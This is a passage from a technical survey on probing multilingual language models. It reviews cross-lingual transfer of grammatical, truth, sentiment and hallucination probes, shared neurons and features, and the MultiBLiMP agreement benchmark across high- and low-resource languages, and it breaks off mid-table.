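Word order alone doesn't explain why probes transfer between languages. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives first, such as German and Chinese, found 84% of the links to French adjectives before the noun and 86% of the links to those after it. Shared word pieces don't fully explain the transfer either, since it also occurred between languages with almost no pieces in common. But Chi and colleagues note that they can't separate the two kinds of sharing for every pair of languages.

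The choice of score affects how languages compare. The five languages labeled Western European in the study (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish) scored 9.3 points higher than the rest on correct links. They led by only 0.041 on the rank correlation, and were slightly behind relative to the baselines.

None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the usual sense, because the researchers needed languages with a large treebank that were also in mBERT's training text. Latvian, which has the fewest speakers, is the closest to a small language. The experiment therefore shows sharing among languages with a fair amount of text, but leaves open whether Yoruba or Marathi benefits in the same way. The researchers also say their methods can't establish that mBERT's predictions depend on the trees.

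### Grammatical labels in unseen languages

In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) tested whether probes transfer to languages with less text. Their probe gives a word several labels at once, such as noun, plural and nominative, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each. They trained one probe on each of seven languages (Afrikaans, Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and Turkish), using 800 sentences per language, and another on all of these except Korean. They then ran the probes, without further training, on Arabic, Chinese, Marathi, Slovenian, Tagalog and Yoruba. mBERT, the model they probed, had been trained on text in all six of these languages.

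They report F1, which combines the share of the probe's "verb" labels that are correct with the share of actual verbs that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Over all labels, the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.97 on the languages they were trained on. On the unseen languages, scores depended heavily on the label:

| Label | Test language | Training language | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | Slovenian | Croatian | 0.70 |
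| All labels | Arabic | Hebrew | up to 0.56 |
| Verb | Tagalog | six languages together | 0.90 |
| Verb | Tagalog | any single language | at most 0.79 |
| Conditional mood | Slovenian | Croatian | 0.95 |
| Nominative case | all that mark it | all the probes | 0 to 0.62 |

Nouns transferred well to all six languages and verbs slightly less well, but adjectives did not. Every probe did badly on Chinese adjectives and worse on those in Tagalog and Yoruba. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that mBERT's training text may have included too little Tagalog and Yoruba for the model to connect their adjectives with those of other languages. Their Wikipedias were among the smallest it was trained on. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese has plenty of text. Languages also differ in what counts as an adjective. Chinese words for qualities such as "tall" behave much like verbs, so a probe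 trained on Spanish or Finnish adjectives may have learned a category that Chinese doesn't have in the same form.

The nominative, the usual case of a subject, is a clearer example of a label that means different things in different languages. In the Spanish data only pronouns are marked nominative, while in the Turkish data nouns, verbs and adjectives can be. The probe trained on Spanish alone scored 0.96 on the Spanish nominative, but the probe trained on six languages together scored 0.14. For Finnish, the score fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. mBERT's vectors evidently encode the Spanish nominative, but in a form that a probe shared with the other languages doesn't detect. A probe's failure to transfer to Yoruba could have the same cause, so it isn't evidence that mBERT hasn't learned Yoruba grammar.

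Some of the successful transfers between languages reflect shared words more than shared grammar. Croatian and Slovenian both use *bi* to mark the conditional, which accounts for the score of 0.95. Hebrew and Arabic are better evidence of shared grammar. The Hebrew probe did better on Arabic than any other single-language probe, even though the two languages have different scripts.

The scores for the languages with the smallest test sets are also the least reliable. The Tagalog test set has 55 sentences with 292 words, and the Marathi one has 47 sentences with 376 words. The Marathi set contains only one relative pronoun, which the Spanish probe recognised, so its F1 for that label is 1.0. The Tagalog verb scores are based on more words, but still so few that a handful of changed answers would narrow the gap between 0.90 and 0.79.

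### The same neurons in different languages

A probe's success across languages doesn't show which parts of the vector it relies on. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, looked for these parts in mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They call each number in a vector a neuron. For every grammatical category in every language, they trained a probe that could make predictions from any subset of the neurons in the last layer. They then selected 50 neurons one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the predictions, and counted how many of these neurons pairs of languages shared.

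On average the overlap was about 20%, or 10 neurons of 50. Two random sets of 50 out of mBERT's 768 would share about three. The researchers also tested each pair of languages separately for an overlap larger than chance, with a correction for the large number of tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed:

| Category | Pairs of languages | mBERT | XLM-R, smaller | XLM-R, larger |
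|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Person | 276 | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |

Grammatical number usually has two values, singular and plural, while case can have many, which languages divide up differently. Stańczak and colleagues found that overlap between languages generally fell as a category's possible values increased. A low-resource language may therefore benefit more from other languages for its plurals than for a large case system. The model may have little to transfer for the noun classes of Bantu languages, which no language in the study has.

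The 43 languages include several with little text, among them Irish, Marathi, Basque and Belarusian. Neuron overlap with other languages rose strongly with the amount of pretraining text. If this overlap reflects borrowing between languages, the languages with the least text benefit least from it, although they need it most. The measurement could produce part of this pattern. Languages with little text also tend to have small treebanks, and a probe trained on few examples picks its 50 neurons less reliably, which lowers the overlap even if the model treats all languages alike. The researchers did not alter any neurons, so the study shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

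*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents were" compared with "the parent was". It used causal mediation analysis, which changes a neuron's value and measures how much the model's output changes. In next-word models, the same neurons affected agreement in different languages. The study also found that agreement depended on a similarly small share of neurons in multilingual and single-language models.

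### Shared features in larger models

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a change to one of them can have side effects. Brinkmann and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its strength in this vector. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one vector. The constant b is the same for all vectors, and ε is the part of the vector that the sum does not reproduce. The researchers trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 and Aya 23, the two models they probed in 23 mostly well-resourced languages.

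For each language and grammatical value, such as plural or past tense, the researchers picked the 32 features with the most influence on the probe's answer. Languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that appeared in the top 32 of at least two languages, the probes' accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features contained most of the information.

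Llama 3 and Aya shared features across languages to a similar extent, although over 90% of Llama 3's training text is English and Aya is designed for 23 languages. A model can therefore develop shared grammatical features without balanced training data. But the autoencoders also learned from mostly English text. They reproduced other languages' vectors well, but they would have had fewer chances to learn a separate direction for a feature specific to Ukrainian or Hebrew, so the vectors may look more shared than they are.

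Removing features from a probe's input shows only which features the probe relies on. To test the model itself, the researchers had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one shared feature to an unusually high or low strength. Changing the right feature often put the translation of a present-tense sentence in the past tense, and seldom affected gender or number. For some grammatical values, changing one feature wasn't enough, and extreme settings sometimes made the model repeat a word endlessly. Some features that strongly affected the probe had little effect on the translations.

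These experiments are good evidence that large models use some grammatical features in more than one language. But all four languages in the translation test have a lot of text, and none of these studies includes a comparable intervention on a low-resource language such as Yoruba or Assamese, where borrowing would matter most.

### Does a model work in English internally?

If models share grammar between languages, they may also have a common working language. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues reported that the middle layers of Llama 2 tended to produce English words even when the task was in other languages. One reading is that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English and translates the result back. Its performance in a low-resource language would then depend on how well it can convert that language to and from English. Brinkmann and colleagues prefer another reading,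 that the languages share concepts, though probably with a bias towards how English treats them.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, ask how much of the English that probes detect inside multilingual models comes from the probing method. They applied two kinds of probe to the same vectors, in up to 12 next-word prediction models and 27 languages.

The first kind decodes a vector into words. A model normally turns only the vector from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The "logit lens" applies this final step to a vector h from an earlier layer:

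p = softmax(W h)

W is the model's own table of output weights, and the probe checks the language of the most probable tokens. The "tuned lens" variant first applies a learned correction to the vector, because vectors in earlier layers may not have the form the final step requires.

The second kind of probe uses only the position of the vector. For each layer, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to each language's vectors. The probe then calculates which distribution a new vector most probably belongs to.

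The two kinds of probe disagreed systematically. The logit lens showed much more English, while the clouds placed the same vectors nearer to the task's languages. The gap was especially wide in models that are moderately good at other languages, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual of the models compared closely, both kinds of probe found little English in the later layers. The tuned lens also favoured the task's languages, but this may be because its correction pushes every vector towards the model's final answer.

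Each method has a bias that could produce its result. The logit lens shows only the words that the output weights produce from a vector, and English words may be easier to reach from a half-processed vector. Each cloud of vectors is fitted to text in one language, so a vector that retains traces of its input will tend to land in the input language's cloud. Both results can also hold at once, since a vector can lie in the Turkish cloud and still decode as English.

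Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's working language directly. They also changed nothing inside the models and left out very low-resource languages. Their results weaken the case that multilingual models use English as their working language, since much of that case rests on decoding, but not the evidence that changing one shared feature alters translations into several languages, which doesn't depend on assigning a language to the models' internal vectors.

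## Truth, sentiment and knowledge

Most of the results so far concern the form of words and sentences, and even the tests that some benchmarks call semantic mostly concern number and gender. To study meaning more directly, researchers train probes to separate true statements from false ones, praise from complaints, or answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A good translation keeps these properties, so researchers can test every language with translations of the same items.

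### City statements and hotel opinions in 16 languages

Li and colleagues did this for 16 languages, nine of which they class as low-resource: Burmese, Hawaiian, Hindi, Kannada, Kazakh, Oriya, Tamil, Telugu and Turkmen. They started from two English datasets and translated both by machine. One has 1,496 true and false statements about which country a city is in, and the other has 1,000 positive and negative opinions about 20 hotels. The models came from two families released in early 2024: Qwen 1.5, in three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the first Gemma, with 2 or 7 billion. For each language and layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the last token's vector, using 80% of the items for training and the rest for testing. These are some of the accuracies on the city statements:

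| Model | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Hindi | Burmese | Kannada | Turkmen | Oriya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
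| Qwen-7B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Probes on the two largest models are almost perfect in English and French but far worse in the low-resource languages. Across the nine of them, Gemma-7B averages 0.72 and Qwen-7B averages 0.51, which is about chance for Qwen-7B. The ranking of languages doesn't simply follow resources, since the Gemma-7B probe does as badly in Chinese as in Hindi, and worse than in Burmese.

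In the high-resource languages, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked around the eleventh. To judge a statement about a city, a model has to connect the city with its country, and the rise shows where the vectors start to reflect that connection. In the low-resource languages, accuracy stayed nearly flat across the layers, so the later layers added little that the probes could detect.

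Li and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between probes trained on different languages. The weights of a logistic regression point in a direction, for example from complaint to praise, and these directions can be compared. For hotel opinions in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French directions had a similarity above 0.6 to the English one in most layers. For languages such as Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, the similarity was typically below 0.3. The model may represent sentiment differently in these languages, but noise could also produce this result. If a probe barely separates praise from complaint, its weights mostly reflect chance features of the training sample and will have little similarity to any other probe's weights. Training two probes on separate halves of the Tamil data would show how much similarity to expect within one language.

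### Scores worse than guessing

Of the 45 scores for low-resource languages, 22 are below 0.50. The likeliest cause is that the probes memorised cities.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark created the city statements in 2023, writing one true and one false statement for each city. Li and colleagues don't mention keeping each pair together when dividing the statements into training and test sets. If they split the statements at random, then for about 80% of the test statements, the training set contained the other statement about the same city, with the opposite label.

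A probe that memorises every label and learns nothing about truth gets that 80% wrong and is at chance on the rest, so it scores about 0.10. A probe that memorises a quarter of the cities scores 0.40, the same as Qwen-7B's score in Kannada. Memorising is easy here because there are only about 1,200 training statements, and four of the five models have vectors of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal in another setting. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly the wrong way round. A score far below chance therefore means that the probe has learned a pattern that is reversed on the test items.

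A flawed split would mostly exaggerate an existing gap between languages. Where the vectors mark truth clearly, as in English, a probe gains little from memorising cities. But the possible flaw makes scores between about 0.3 and 0.6 almost impossible to interpret, because memorising could be hiding a weak but real signal. Putting both statements about a city on the same side of the split would solve the problem.

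The translations are another weakness. The prompt asks whether the statement is "Positive or Negative", which is an odd way to ask about truth, and some translations of it are worse. The Burmese one contains the word for "atom", and the Tamil one asks whether a "testimony" is honest. These errors may matter little, because every statement in a language follows the same prompt, and Burmese has Gemma-7B's highest score among the nine languages. Errors in names are more serious, because a mistranslated city name can make a true statement meaningless. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), some systems translating facts into Hindi turned the company Future Shop into a "shop of the future" and the title "Spectre" into "ghosts".

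Script seems to matter too. In Qwen-7B, the three low-resource languages written in Latin or Cyrillic letters (Hawaiian, Kazakh and Turkmen) score 0.65 to 0.67, while the six with other scripts score 0.39 to 0.50. A city's name often looks the same in Turkmen as in English, so the model can use what it learned about the city from English text. In Kannada script, the name is a different and probably longer string of tokens. Datta and colleagues found that models answered fewer questions correctly in languages that needed more tokens per byte of text, such as Bengali and Urdu.

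Hindi is a poor fit for the low-resource group. It has far more web text than Hawaiian, yet four of the five models score lower on Hindi. Grouping the languages by resources hides this difference, which may come from script.

### Truth in larger models

Li and colleagues' models are small and nearly three years old. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across statements and their negations, so larger models might also represent it more consistently across languages.

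*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight post-trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. It compared each model's own verdict, meaning how strongly the model favoured the answer TRUE over FALSE, with a linear probe on the model's internal vectors. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance).

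| | English | Average of the other seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |

When the language changes, the probe's score drops about half as much as the score of the model's own answers. So part of the gap comes from weaker information in the vectors, and the rest from how the model turns its vectors into an answer. The second part can be large. When asked in Arabic, the 3-billion-parameter Llama did no better than guessing (0.523), while a probe on its vectors scored 0.871.

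Ahmad and colleagues then changed the vectors to see whether the models could use this information. For each language, they applied

h′ = (h − μ) R + μ_en

to the vector h at up to three layers. Here μ and μ_en are the average vectors for claims in that language and in English, and R is a rotation fitted to 750 translated pairs.

A small example shows why this could help. Suppose the model represents each claim as two numbers and uses the first to classify it as true or false. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). Only the second number separates these, so the model does no better than guessing. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating a quarter turn clockwise moves every claim to the position of its English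 counterpart.

The correction raised the average verdict score outside English from 0.823 to 0.859, and the small Llama's Arabic score from 0.523 to 0.841. A rotation and a shift can be reversed exactly, so they can't add information about the claims. Fitting the rotation to mismatched pairs lowered the score to 0.621, well below the unchanged models' score. The improvement from the correction is stronger evidence than a probing score alone, because it shows that the models can act on the information once it is in the form they use for English.

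The gap between English and the other languages was smaller in the two larger models, but it did not shrink steadily with size. The probe's score fell from 0.927 in English to 0.857 in the other languages for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, from 0.935 to 0.931 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 0.942 to 0.891 for the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek. All eight languages have a lot of text, so these results do not show how well the probe would work in low-resource languages such as Oriya or Hawaiian.

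A technical fault in the same study could have been mistaken for a language gap. DeepSeek first ran with a tokenizer that dropped all non-Latin text, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. Its verdicts scored 0.501 in Chinese and 0.517 in Russian. With the right tokenizer, they scored 0.855 and 0.876.

### Does the question have an answer?

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, studied knowledge using pairs of questions with true and false premises, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?" The pairs were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. GPT-4o translated the questions and linguists checked the translations. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token's vector in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models to predict whether the premise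 was true. The labels don't record whether the model knows the answer.

Transfer between languages worked best in the middle and upper-middle layers, and it depended on the direction. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe trained on English scored 89% on English but only 79% on Khmer, even at the best layer for transfer. Probes trained on Khmer lost much less when tested on other languages. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the English vectors contain the features that mark a false premise in Khmer, plus others that Khmer lacks. Part of the difference may arise simply because a probe that starts from a lower score in its own language has less room to drop.

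Much of the loss comes from where each language's vectors lie. Adding the difference between two languages' average vectors recovered a good part of it. A full linear map, fitted to translated questions, nearly closed the gap:

W = argmin ‖X_s − X_t W‖²

X_s and X_t hold the vectors of the same questions in the probe's language and in the tested language. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe trained on Malay gave the best result for Khmer, 88%, after such a mapping. So a probe trained on another language can help with a low-resource language, but fitting the map still requires parallel text. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, an unrestricted linear map lowered the verdict's score to 0.786. They put the mapped vectors back into the model for later layers to process, whereas Xiao and colleagues only passed theirs to a probe.

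The models often failed to use information that the probes could detect. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 handled 20% of the false-premise questions correctly in Vietnamese, and 44% after a hint that the premise might be false. The hint raised the figure only from 8% to 12% in Khmer, and from 0.7% to 2% in Lao. So a probe may detect a false premise in Khmer that the model rarely handles correctly, even with the hint.

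### Probes for wrong answers

Datta and colleagues labelled the models' own answers as right or wrong, which comes closer to whether a model knows something. They asked four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters about capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They added multiple-choice questions in all of these except Urdu. A small neural probe then predicted from the vector of the first generated token whether the answer was right. These are averages over the four models, worked out from the percentage drops that the researchers report:

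| Questions | Language | Correct answers | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | English | 77% | 0.79 |
| Capitals | Urdu | about 26% | about 0.70 |
| Humanities, multiple choice | English | 66% | 0.79 |
| Humanities, multiple choice | Bengali | about 42% | about 0.62 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that scarce text reduces the probes' performance much less than the accuracy of the answers. They divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in AUROC and take the base-10 logarithm. In one model, accuracy on capitals was 51 points lower in Bengali than in English, while AUROC differed by one point, which gives log₁₀ 51 = 1.71.

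That ratio compares scales with different baselines. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but 25% accuracy on a four-option question and almost 0% on an open question about capitals. On the humanities questions, Bengali keeps about two fifths of the English lead over guessing, for both the answers and the probe. On capitals, the Urdu probe keeps about 70% of the English lead, while the answers keep only a third. The conclusion therefore holds for recalling facts but not for the multiple-choice questions.

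These probes were trained and tested on the same language. When Datta and colleagues trained them on English alone, using the model's attention outputs, AUROC on capital cities fell by about a third in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, to near chance. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss. A detector trained only on English is of little use in Urdu without some labelled Urdu answers.

*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) found a steeper decline with a more elaborate detector that combines statistics from many layers. On question-answer pairs translated from English, its AUROC for Mistral-7B was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. The best competing method reached only 0.62 in Amharic. The scores fall in order of the languages' resources, but their absolute values may be inflated. In one of the two datasets, the correct answers came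 from a quiz collection and the wrong ones from a small language model, so a detector could partly succeed by recognising the source.

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, report that probing accuracy was generally stable across 14 languages, including Basque, Catalan, Farsi and Hindi. These scores give no reason to think that the model, Llama 3, encodes the difference between true and invented answers as well in Basque as in English. The probes were trained to detect a conflict between a text in the prompt and what Llama 3 had learned in training, then applied to invented answers. All 2,401 multilingual answers were invented, so accuracy was just the share that a probe flagged, and a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100% in every language. On the study's hallucination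 data overall, AUROC stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level.

### Why the gaps differ in size

The choice of languages explains some of the disagreement. The gap is small in Ahmad and colleagues' study, whose least-resourced languages are Turkish and Polish, and large in tests that include Oriya or Amharic. The difference in behaviour persists in newer models. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) measured how often Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other models invented content when answering in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Rates were consistently higher in the lower-resource languages, and highest in Icelandic.

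Probe scores also depend heavily on the dataset. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that truth probes transfer poorly to new datasets and are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors, even within one language. Machine translation introduces similar rewording and errors. A probe's score on Amharic can therefore fall because the translated sentences are unusual, even if the model encodes the underlying facts.

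Evidence on machine-translated tests is mixed. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) evaluated twelve models on an English truthfulness test that professionals had translated into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The models did worst in Basque, but the gap was smaller than expected, and the researchers judged machine translation good enough to extend such tests to other languages. The study measured the models' answers, not what they encode internally, and all four languages may be easier for translation systems than Oriya or Hawaiian.

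Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. One of Alvi and colleagues' test conversations is about Robert Downey Jr.'s films, which a model has probably read about mostly in English. Such items test whether knowledge learned in English can be read out when the prompt is in Amharic, not what the model learned from Amharic text. Some languages have suitable native data. The datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) include 1,987 Kurdish texts labelled for sentiment and 752 isiZulu news articles labelled by topic.

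Probes need baselines even on native text. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), probes identified the type of a question from the vectors of Glot500, a model trained on about 500 languages. In English the best probe scored 97.3%, against 83.6% for the better of two classifiers that used only weighted word counts. In Arabic the probe scored 85.7% and word counts 97.4%, so the Arabic result gives no evidence that the vectors made question type easier to identify than the words themselves did.

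### Word senses, semantic roles and links between sentences

Truth and sentiment are only a small part of meaning. A probe can recognise that a review is positive from a few words of praise, even if the model doesn't represent which guest complained about which room. Testing more of meaning would require probes for semantic roles (who acted and who was affected) and word senses (whether "bank" means a riverside or a company). None of the studies described here trains such a probe in a low-resource language. Kumar and colleagues' relations, which come from the tradition of Pāṇini, are the closest to semantic roles, but in "the key opened the door" they treat the key as the doer, like any other grammatical subject.

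*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) examines another part of meaning, the relations between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. It found that these relations aligned best across languages in the middle layers. In the higher layers, accuracy fell by almost half for Turkish and Thai, and less for Chinese. Probing only the last layer would have greatly underestimated how well models encode these relations in Turkish and Thai.

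Researchers made test data for true and false statements by translating English items, but this doesn't work for word senses. Many languages have separate words for the two meanings of "bank", so the ambiguity disappears in translation, and an English dataset doesn't include the ambiguous words of Oriya or Swahili. Someone who knows the language has to collect and label those words.

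## Choosing the grammatical sentence in up to 101 languages

Linguists have annotated real sentences in well over a hundred languages, and tests of grammar can use these sentences. A program can make one ungrammatical by changing the form of a single word. The original and the altered sentence form a minimal pair, and a model passes if it gives the original a higher probability.

This test is a useful check on probing because it doesn't involve training a classifier. The researcher needs no labelled training set, doesn't have to choose a layer or word piece, and can't mistake what a probe has learned for what the model has learned. The test also shows what the model does with a sentence, not just what its vectors contain.

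### One pair, step by step

A next-word model gives a sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. For example, a test might compare "Many details remain to be worked out" with an altered version that has "remains". "Many details" contributes the same amount to both versions. If the model gives "remain" a probability of 0.04 and "remains" 0.0004, and gives the rest of the sentence 0.001 after "remain" and 0.0005 after "remains", the remaining probabilities multiply to 0.00004 and 0.0000002. The correct sentence is then 200 times as probable, so the model passes. Researchers usually state the model's margin on the pair as the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, here ln 200, or about 5.3.

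Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model passes:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ [1 if P(correct) > P(altered), otherwise 0]

N is the number of pairs, and random guessing would score 50%. The measure compares whole sentences, not just the two verb forms, so it also works in languages where the verb comes first. In those languages, the mismatch appears only at the subject.

The pair comes from Chen and Jumelet, who found that the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 passes it and the post-trained version fails. So a large model can get simple agreement wrong even in English.

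### Building the pairs from treebanks

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) contains 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages. Each pair tests agreement between a subject and its verb or participle in number, person or gender. A program makes the pairs in four steps.

It first searches the Universal Dependencies treebanks for nouns that are the subject of a verb. It skips sentences with typos or foreign words. It also skips subjects joined by "and", because their grammatical number can be unclear.

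Next it checks whether the language really requires agreement. In Turkish, "the boys are walking" can be *oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. A model that gives the second version the higher probability has made no mistake, so the pair would be unfair. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in the treebank. These are the figures for sentences with the subject first:

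| | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects that have a plural verb | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Singular subjects that have a singular verb | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The program drops a pattern if its share is significantly below 90%, so it makes no pairs from Turkish plural subjects. It keeps patterns whose share is significantly above 90% and those with too few examples to decide. In 14 of the 101 languages, it kept only patterns with too few examples to decide.

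In the third step, the program looks up the verb in the treebank and in UniMorph, a database of word forms, and swaps in a form with a different number, person or gender. Finally, it samples at most 100 pairs for each pattern, favouring rare words and structures so that a few common verbs don't dominate the score.

The 128,321 pairs are too many to check by hand, and some are weaker tests than they seem. One printed Spanish example is *Ninguno de los dos escritores ha colaborado en los guiones* ("Neither of the two writers has worked on the scripts"), in which the program changed *colaborado* to *colaborados*. A Spanish participle never takes a plural ending after *ha*, so a model can pass this pair without relating the participle to the writers.

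The benchmark also leaves out much of the world's grammar. It tests number agreement between subject and verb in 90 languages, but person agreement on participles in only three. It lacks languages without such agreement, like Chinese and Japanese, and all Bantu languages, including Swahili, where the verb agrees with the subject's noun class. Most of its languages are Indo-European.

### What 42 models got right

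Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models from seven families, in base and post-trained versions. They ranked the languages by their frequency in Common Crawl and averaged accuracy over the least frequent 60%, the next 30% and the most frequent 10%. OLMo 2, in the last row, was trained mainly on English.

| Model | Least frequent 60% | Next 30% | Most frequent 10% | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
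| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, base | 77.2 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 99.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion, base | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, base | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, post-trained | 73.1 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, base | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 82.7 |

The base models have similar scores on English but differ more in the other columns. OLMo 2 has the best English score but the lowest average. Every model scores about 18 to 25 points lower on the least frequent languages than on English.

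Larger models do better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter version in 48 languages and significantly worse in none, although the gain was at most 10 points in any language. With model family and size held constant, post-training lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points.

The language mix in pretraining seems to matter more than the mix in post-training. EuroLLM, pretrained on 35 mostly European languages, significantly outperformed the similarly sized Llama 3 in 19 of the 32 that appear in the benchmark. Aya, post-trained on 23 languages, did so in only 8 of the 18 that appear there. Both did worse than Llama 3 in languages outside these sets, so the extra training in some languages didn't visibly help the others.

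Jumelet and colleagues also measured what makes a pair hard. Margins shrink when a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are", but distance alone doesn't reduce them. They also shrink when the tokenizer splits the correct verb form into more pieces than the altered one, a disadvantage unrelated to grammar.

### Small models trained on one language

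A low score in Northern Sami could mean that its agreement is hard, that the sentence pairs are faulty, or that the large models have learned too little of the language. The Goldfish models help separate these explanations. Each is a small model trained on a single language, with up to a gigabyte of text depending on how much is available. The benchmark study gives their size as 125 million parameters in one place and 500 million in another. Even at the higher figure, the largest Llama 3 is more than a hundred times bigger.

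| Language | Goldfish | Llama 3, 70 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sami | 96.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Wolof | 97.0 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Welsh | 99.4 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Icelandic | 98.4 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
| Erzya | 73.7 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| English | 96.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages, and in 14 of them they significantly outperformed every other model tested. They did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 languages and worse in 7. Over all 70 languages, Goldfish scored only slightly higher than Gemma 3 (93.8% versus 93.2%), because the big models do as well or better in languages with plentiful text.

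In Northern Sami, one model gets 97% of the pairs right, which shows that the pairs are sound and that the available text is enough to learn the agreement. The large models' 25-point shortfall must therefore come from how they were trained or from having to handle many languages at once, and Jumelet and colleagues leave open which.

Memorisation could exaggerate the lead a little. The correct sentences come from published treebanks, while the altered ones have never appeared anywhere. If a treebank sentence is also in a model's training text, the model will tend to assign it a higher probability. This overlap is more likely when developers have gathered nearly all the text that exists in a language.

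### Accuracy by resource tier

Chen and Jumelet tested newer models on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, with 121,305 pairs. The table shows averages over the largest model in each of six families, using the four tiers of web text introduced at the start. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
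|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |
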